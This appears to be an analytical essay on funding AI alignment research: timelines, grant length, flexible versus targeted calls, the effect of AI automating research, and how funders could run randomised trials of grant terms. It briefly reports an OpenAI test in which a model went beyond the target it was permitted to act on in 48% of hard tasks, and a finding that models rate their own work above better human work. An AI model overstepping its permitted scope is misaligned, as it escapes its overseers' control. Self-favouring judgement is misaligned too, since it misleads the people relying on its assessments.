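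In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Erdil doubts that AI systems can keep speeding up AI research for long with a fixed supply of computing power and data. He gives a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, such a feedback loop will produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took the other side, puts the chance above 50%.

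If the useful period ends when AI reaches the level each forecaster describes, Erdil's median roughly matches the table's 5% row and Patel's "couple of years" roughly matches the 30% row. An HHMI-style appointment would then keep about two-thirds of its value on Erdil's forecast and about 7% on Patel's.

A funder who agrees with Patel should therefore mostly pay people who already know the field to do projects that last months and produce results AI companies can apply to their next few models. The funder should also give them plenty of computing power. A doctoral scholarship or a seven-year appointment would mostly produce results too late. Under Erdil's forecast, both can be good investments, and the delay in HHMI's gains is a moderate drawback.

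Most funders will be unsure who is right, and planning for the average would be a mistake. If a funder gives equal weight to yearly chances of 5% and 30%, the expected gain from a long appointment is 2.6 units, whereas using the average rate of 17.5% gives only 1.6. About 90% of the 2.6 units comes from the 5% case. Long appointments are therefore mainly a bet on longer timelines, and the funder needs other grants in case AI arrives sooner.

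The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument in *Broad Timelines* (2026). His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance of it happening within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. He thinks people working on AI safety probably undervalue such projects. He also concedes that direct work on safety may be worth more now because fewer people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

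Ord wrote in March, before much of the evidence that changed Patel's mind. Forecasts can change a lot during a single grant. Ord reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI as good as top experts at almost everything was 2030, but by November Kokotajlo thought AI would probably surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median had been 2045 for the automation of remote work. A funder that bases grant length on the latest forecast may regret the choice before the first grant ends.

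### Which work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considers the order in which people should do different kinds of work. He starts from what he calls nearsightedness: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see which research will help. Someone who starts early may work on the wrong problem, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

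Other work is more valuable early on. Ord's examples are finding out which direction to take, training, and recruiting people who will recruit others. Research that has to proceed in stages also needs an early start because extra staff can't make up for lost time, although he was less certain how early it must begin. He recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth for about a decade, and on specific research in the following decades.

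That first decade is over. If Patel is right, now is the time for specific research, and newcomers who start a three-year training programme may finish when nobody needs them. If Erdil is right, there is still time to train people and to start theoretical work that has to go through several stages. Funders who accept Ord's reasoning but disagree about timelines could therefore fund quite different people.

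Better tools can make waiting worthwhile even when time is fairly short. Suppose a project takes three years of one person's work, and in two years AI will make such work three times as fast. A researcher who starts now will finish in two years and four months, while one who waits two years will finish in three years but do only one year of work. Waiting saves 16 months of labour and delays the result by eight months. This is worthwhile for a routine experiment, but not for research that others need before they can begin.

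### How quickly results go out of date

Alignment research done by humans could stay useful until 2040 even if findings about particular models go out of date every few months. A new model can behave differently from earlier ones even if nobody's timeline has changed, so a funder has to consider the risk of outdated findings separately from the risk of short timelines.

OpenAI tested whether its models, when facing a difficult or impossible task, go beyond the target they have permission to act on. According to the announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A researcher with a two-year grant to study how often OpenAI's best model oversteps would have seen the main figure drop to zero. However, OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a model that passes it could still overstep in other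 situations. A score of zero also means that the test can't show whether the next model is any better.

Measurements of AI ability also become outdated quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks the share of real freelance projects that AI completes at least as well as a paid professional. The best system scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out, but Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Although these figures don't measure alignment, researchers need to know what a model can do to judge how much harm it could cause if it were misaligned. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

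The research group Epoch AI had to repeat its work within a month. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on the group's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded it by the standards they apply to people. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. By mid-November both had successors, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, scored Fable 5.2 at 82%. Some of the increase may come from differences between the two rounds. The more general finding, that the best models still fell short of Epoch's staff, held in both rounds.

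Nobody seems to have measured how long different kinds of alignment results last, but these cases suggest a rough order. Numbers that describe one model go out of date fastest. Tests stay useful longer, until models pass them completely or developers train on similar cases.

Comparisons between methods may stay valid even longer. The exact percentages from the Claude Sonnet 4 experiments apply only to an old model, but the advantage of training on ethical advice over training on cases like the test could easily hold for newer ones. Researchers can check by repeating the comparison. However, a method might work for five generations of models and suddenly fail on the sixth, once AI systems can outsmart the people supervising them.

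A theoretical result can become irrelevant as AI changes, even though it remains true. In one project that the AI Security Institute funds, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford study a training procedure whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make models more predictable. The mathematics will still be valid after current models are replaced, but whether it makes AI safer depends on whether the procedure works at scale and developers adopt it. Theory that assumes little about how developers build AI stays relevant longest, but it is often the hardest to apply to a particular system.

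### Whether to write a new call or trust the researcher

Slow funding decisions make research less valuable if its results quickly become outdated. Azoulay and colleagues report that HHMI's renewal reviews took six weeks and required five papers and a short proposal. NIH reviews took at least three months, and scientists often had to submit an application several times. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy aimed to answer first applications within two weeks and reach a decision within about two months, though it expected larger grants to need more discussion.

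The Alignment Project was slower. It launched in July 2025 and announced its first grants in the first half of 2026, after a two-stage review. Fast Grants had shown that a funder can decide in 48 hours, but it did so during an emergency, when it was obvious what subject to fund. A careful review that takes a few months makes sense for research that will matter for a decade, but it is hard to justify for a test of a model that its developer will soon replace.

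Supporters of targeted calls can argue that rapid change makes them more useful. When a new model misbehaves in an unexpected way, a funder can ask for work on that problem and attract people who would otherwise have continued their existing work. Short projects also let the funder redirect its money at every round. In its call, Open Philanthropy said that single projects would typically last six months to two years. A funder that has appointed twenty people for seven years each has to rely on them to notice what has changed.

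The opposite argument is that any list of topics goes stale while the funder is processing applications. Open Philanthropy itself thought its priorities would probably change. Suppose a funder takes two months to write a call for proposals, leaves it open for two, takes two more to choose the winners, and then waits a year for results. The results arrive 18 months after the funder chose the topics. A researcher who already has flexible funding and spots the same problem could finish in 12 months.

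How much those six months matter depends on how durable the result is. Suppose leading models change every six months. If a finding has a 50% chance of surviving each change, the chance that it holds for the current model is 25% after 12 months and 12.5% after 18. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each change, those chances are 81% and 73%. Saving six months through flexible money therefore doubles the chance that a fragile result still holds, but makes little difference for a durable one.

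That seems to favour flexible support for the same work that people usually assign to short calls, such as tests of the latest models. But flexibility helps only if researchers use it. Some HHMI investigators waited years before changing direction, even though HHMI encouraged them to take risks. A funder may also hear about a new problem before researchers do, for instance from an AI company that has not yet published it.

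A funder can give a few good teams secure money for several years and offer small, fast supplements when a particular model needs study. Teams wouldn't have to apply from scratch for a supplement, and could refuse it if they thought the question unimportant. A funder of theory has less reason to hurry and more reason to let researchers ignore the newest model.

### When AI systems do much of the research

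All the biomedical studies describe people who think up ideas, run experiments and worry about losing their funding. AI systems are taking over some of that work. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 its Claude models led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

METR spent 11 weeks studying the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic. It estimated that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the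 evidence that the evaluators found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

Alignment research may not speed up as much as this, because so much of it lacks agreed measures of success. Hong found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Ethan Mollick (2026) is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls the model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a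 computer, but he also found important gaps, which are harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple errors.

Ord told Robert Wiblin in a 2026 interview that the chances of AI driving its own improvement depend largely on whether progress needs many small steps or rare creative ideas. Current models may manage the small steps but haven't yet shown that they can produce the rare ideas. Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but accepts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive.

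A language model has no salary or laboratory to lose, so a longer grant won't change its tendency to rely on its first attempt, though better training or instructions might. Manso's theory still applies to the person who chooses the AI systems' projects, because that person can lose their job if the chosen project fails.

Cheap AI labour could nevertheless make that person less cautious. In the earlier two-period example, the known method works half the time and the new one has a 40% chance of working. If AI can first run one trial of the new method at no cost, the researcher will pick whichever method then looks better and use it in both periods.

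| Terms of the funding | Known method throughout | New method first | Free trial, then the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both periods, free to switch | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| Money stops at the first failure | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.03 |

When a trial is free, the researcher can explore under either arrangement, because a failed trial doesn't count against anyone. If AI made most trials free, HHMI's tolerance of early failure would matter less, and access to computing power would matter more.

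The trial has to be reasonably accurate. A researcher with secure funding who follows its result in both periods gains only if the result is right more than about 65% of the time, compared with 94% when exploring uses up half the grant. A model that prefers its own work to better work might not reach even 65% if it also judges the trial. Some ideas also can't be tested cheaply. AI can quickly test a new way to detect lies in current models, but it can't experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

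Biomedical evidence on how to treat researchers may therefore remain relevant longest for the people who choose the questions and check the answers. A funder would need to judge them differently from how economists judged HHMI investigators, because once AI can produce competent papers cheaply, the number of papers mostly measures how much computing power a researcher had. Reviewers would learn more by asking why a researcher chose a question, which of the AI's results they rejected, and whether those rejections were correct.

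## Comparisons that alignment funders could run themselves

A funder that doubts whether the HHMI result applies to alignment could test this by giving some grantees longer or freer grants than others and comparing what they do. It could also follow the applicants it rejected. No alignment funder seems to have published either kind of comparison, but funders in other fields have run enough experiments to show which designs are practical.

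### Random grant terms, lotteries and near misses

The most direct test of the HHMI result is to assign grant terms at random. The funder chooses its winners as usual, then draws lots to decide who gets two years of money and who gets five. It draws lots again to decide who must stick to the proposed project and who may drop it. With 100 winners, each combination of terms goes to 25 people, but the funder can still compare 50 grants with 50 others on either length or freedom. This would separate the effects of the two terms, which HHMI offered together. To find out whether freedom helps more when the grant is long, the funder would need about four times as many projects for the same precision.

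Every winner still gets a grant, so this design is easier to defend than a lottery for the money itself. But it doesn't measure how the terms affect who applies, which Myers and Tham thought mattered more than how winners behave. To measure that, a funder could invite randomly chosen universities to apply for the long grants.

A funder can measure the effect of winning a grant by running a lottery among proposals near the funding line. It accepts the proposals its review panel rates best, rejects the weak ones, draws lots among the rest and then follows both winners and losers. Comparing the lottery's winners with the proposals accepted outright also gives some idea of how much the panel's judgement adds. Sharma, Watney and colleagues (2022) proposed this comparison for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in *Piloting and Evaluating NSF Science Lottery Grants*. If the lottery's winners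 did about as well as the panel's choices, NSF would have some evidence that its selection process is too burdensome.

Most funders that use lotteries draw among all proposals above a quality threshold, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Such a lottery can reject an excellent proposal and fund one that is clearly worse. Drawing only among proposals whose quality reviewers can't tell apart avoids this problem. AI safety funders also face close decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* gives fictionalised examples of grants the fund only just accepted or rejected, such as a six-month stipend for independent research.

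A funder that doesn't want to draw lots can compare applicants just above its funding line with those just below it, as economists did for NIH and the ERC. It has to track everyone, including people who never apply again. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports that rejected applicants who applied again had a higher citation impact than applicants who had won the first time. People whose work goes well after a rejection are more likely to reapply, so this probably doesn't mean that rejection helped them.

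### What other funders have found

In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council began choosing by lottery among applicants who had passed an initial review, which created a randomised trial of winning a grant. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of these researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the losers' rate (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39), and the ratio for citations was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43). The trial couldn't rule out a one-third fall in publications or a 39% rise, which is as large as the estimated effect of an HHMI appointment on the number of papers. HERC, the health economics centre at Oxford, calls the results inconclusive but "an important proof-of-concept".

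The British Academy has used a lottery since 2022 for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences. About 60% of applications pass its quality check and enter the draw. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round, and that researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage won 17% of awards, up from 11%. The academy extended the trial to 2028 because three years were too short to collect research outcomes from grants that last up to two years. Women's share of approved proposals at the Volkswagen Foundation rose from one in six to one in four after the foundation introduced a partial lottery. Both are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the same years may have contributed.

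Funders can also test a selection rule without funding anyone. A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggested something similar, relying more on strong individual support. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) tested which rule would have best identified the papers that researchers later cited most, among 10,625 rejected by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. With extra places equal to 10% of the accepted papers, picking the highest average scores beat picking papers with one unusually keen reviewer by 7.75 percentile points. The papers with one keen reviewer did about as well as papers drawn at random.

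This is evidence against golden tickets in a field close to alignment. But citations are a poor measure of progress in alignment, and a reviewer who gives one high score among many may be less convinced than one who uses their only ticket. Any alignment funder that keeps its reviewers' scores could repeat the analysis with a better measure.

### How many projects a trial needs

For a trial with two equal groups, the number of projects needed in each is roughly

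n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d, which is called the trial's power. The last column of the table uses the same two percentages for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a researcher changed topic.

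| Projects in each arm | Smallest difference with 80% power | If 30% do something in one arm, share needed in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.72 standard deviations | 64% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 49% |
| 400 | 0.20 | 39% |

A difference of 0.56 standard deviations is large. If quality follows a bell curve, the average project in the better arm would beat 71% of those in the other, compared with 58% if the difference were 0.20.

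The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications, so an experiment that randomised the terms of its grants would have had only 30 projects in each arm. If the institute had instead chosen all 60 by lottery from the 101 shortlisted applicants, it could have compared 60 winners with 41 losers and detected a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, but it would have had to ignore its own ranking of the shortlist. Only an experiment on the applications themselves could have had 400 in each arm. For instance, the institute could have sent half the applicants a list of priority topics and the other half only the broad goal, then compared their proposals.

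Breakthroughs are harder to study because they are rare. Suppose that better terms double the share of projects that produce one, from 5% to 10%. The number needed in each arm is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

That makes 860 funded projects, more than the number of applications the Alignment Project received and about 14 times the number it funded.

Even large funders would struggle with such numbers. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2024) planned a hypothetical trial comparing a lottery with panel decisions at a British health research programme. The trial would need 132 funded studies in each arm to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 90% power. If the programme received 180 suitable applications a year and funded 20% of them, allocating the grants would take 7.3 years, and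 the effects on patients would not be known until about year 17.

A small trial can also exaggerate the difference it finds. If the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations and each arm has 50 projects, the trial has only about a 17% chance of detecting it. When it does, the estimate will be at least 0.39, about twice the true difference. A funder should therefore publish the whole range of effects that fit its data, and shouldn't treat a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none.

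### Judging the work blind

Outside reviewers can compare finished projects without knowing each researcher's funding terms. The funder would remove names and acknowledgements, but in a small field reviewers will still recognise some of the work. The funder could check how well the blinding worked by asking reviewers to guess each project's funding terms.

The more reviewers disagree, the more projects a trial needs. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* reports that a measure of agreement in British grant reviews, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. If this measures the reliability of the reviewers' average score, the number of projects needed is the usual sample size divided by it. To detect a true difference of half a standard deviation, a trial would need 63 projects in each arm with perfectly reliable scores, 90 with nine reviewers and 157 with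 three. Alignment reviewers from different schools of thought may agree less than the British reviewers did.

### What alignment organisations have published

Alignment funders have mostly published information about the people they supported. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), an outside evaluator looked up what early grantees had done. This can show whether they were productive, but not what they would have done without the money. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that because giving is "hits-based", a few successes can prove the programme's value. Its examples include early funding for Timaeus, a research group that later merged with another organisation and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient. One success like this may well justify many failures, but it doesn't show whether another funder would have backed Timaeus, or whether a different way of choosing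 grantees would have found more groups like it.

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published a comparison group or tracked its rejected applicants. She proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff by whether they work full-time on AI safety 18 months later, since that information is often public. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme, replied that Coefficient had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. ML4Good, another programme, published its own assessment after reading her audit and plans to add a comparison group.

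MATS already has much of the data. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, of whom about 120 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. If none of the 63 got in later, comparing them with those who received offers could detect a difference as large as 80% of one group still working in the field and 60% of the other. Some of that difference would come from mentors choosing better applicants. In three earlier rounds, application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows. That suggests selection is noisy, but mentors rated only the people they had admitted, so it doesn't show how similar the rejected applicants were to them.

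Coefficient already pays for research on other funders' methods through a grants programme it shares with UKRI, Britain's main public research funder. Coefficient could ask the same researchers to study its own grants.

### What a funder could learn soon

Within about 18 months, a funder could see whether people with longer or freer grants were more likely to change topic, take on risky projects, finish what they started and stay in the field. Outsiders could rate each project's risk before anyone knew how it turned out. These outcomes are common enough for a trial with 100 projects in each arm to detect large effects.

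These comparisons would show whether longer or freer grants lead alignment researchers to explore more, but not whether the extra exploration produces better work. An early check could also miss researchers who wait for a renewal before changing direction, as some HHMI investigators did.

A trial of grant length needs to compare lengths that differ a lot. If extending grants from five years to seven raised the share of researchers taking on a risky project from 30% to 33%, a trial would need about 3,800 researchers in each arm to detect the difference. Comparing one-year grants with five-year grants is more promising.

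Funders could also pool their data. Four funders that each randomised the lengths of 50 grants would together have 100 grants in each arm. They would need to agree in advance on the lengths, outcomes and dates, and each would have to randomise its own grants separately so that differences between funders weren't mistaken for effects of grant length. More evidence may come from NSF, which announced in August 2026 that many of its new funding calls would allow structured experiments, including on how long awards last.

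### Delay, fairness and the best applicants

Kidd's main objection to randomising admissions is that time is short. MATS's most important results appear 6 to 18 months after the programme ends, and its mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the best applicants. Thomas-Walters replied that studying past applicants wouldn't require anyone to change how they choose fellows.

The delay matters much less for early outcomes than for late ones. If there is a 10% chance each year that human alignment research stops being useful, results that take 18 months have an 85% chance of arriving in time, against 59% for results that take five years. At 30% a year, the chances fall to 59% and 17%. The funder also needs time to use the results to make better grants, so on the shortest timelines a new trial is harder to justify than a study of existing records.

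Lotteries can also waste applicants' time if people write full proposals and then lose a draw. A German foundation avoided much of this by asking for a short outline first, then drawing lots to choose 500 people to write full proposals, as Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* describes. Luebber, Krach and colleagues estimate in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that this reduced the overall cost. But a lottery held before anyone has judged the proposals can exclude the strongest applicant, which is a serious drawback in a field where some topics have few experts.

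Times Higher Education's *Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders* (2021) reports that funding chiefs who had pioneered lotteries said the savings were negligible and the risks to their reputations considerable. Applicants may mind lotteries less. In the magazine's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the British Academy's chief executive said that rejected applicants had become more accepting of the outcome.

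Someone who works with ML4Good raised the separate problem that a comparison near the cutoff leaves out the strongest participants. The programme expects the best three people in a class of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make less difference to them. Neither has data to settle this. Randomising grant terms would include the strongest researchers, because everyone who wins a grant takes part, but a single round would have too few of them to analyse separately.
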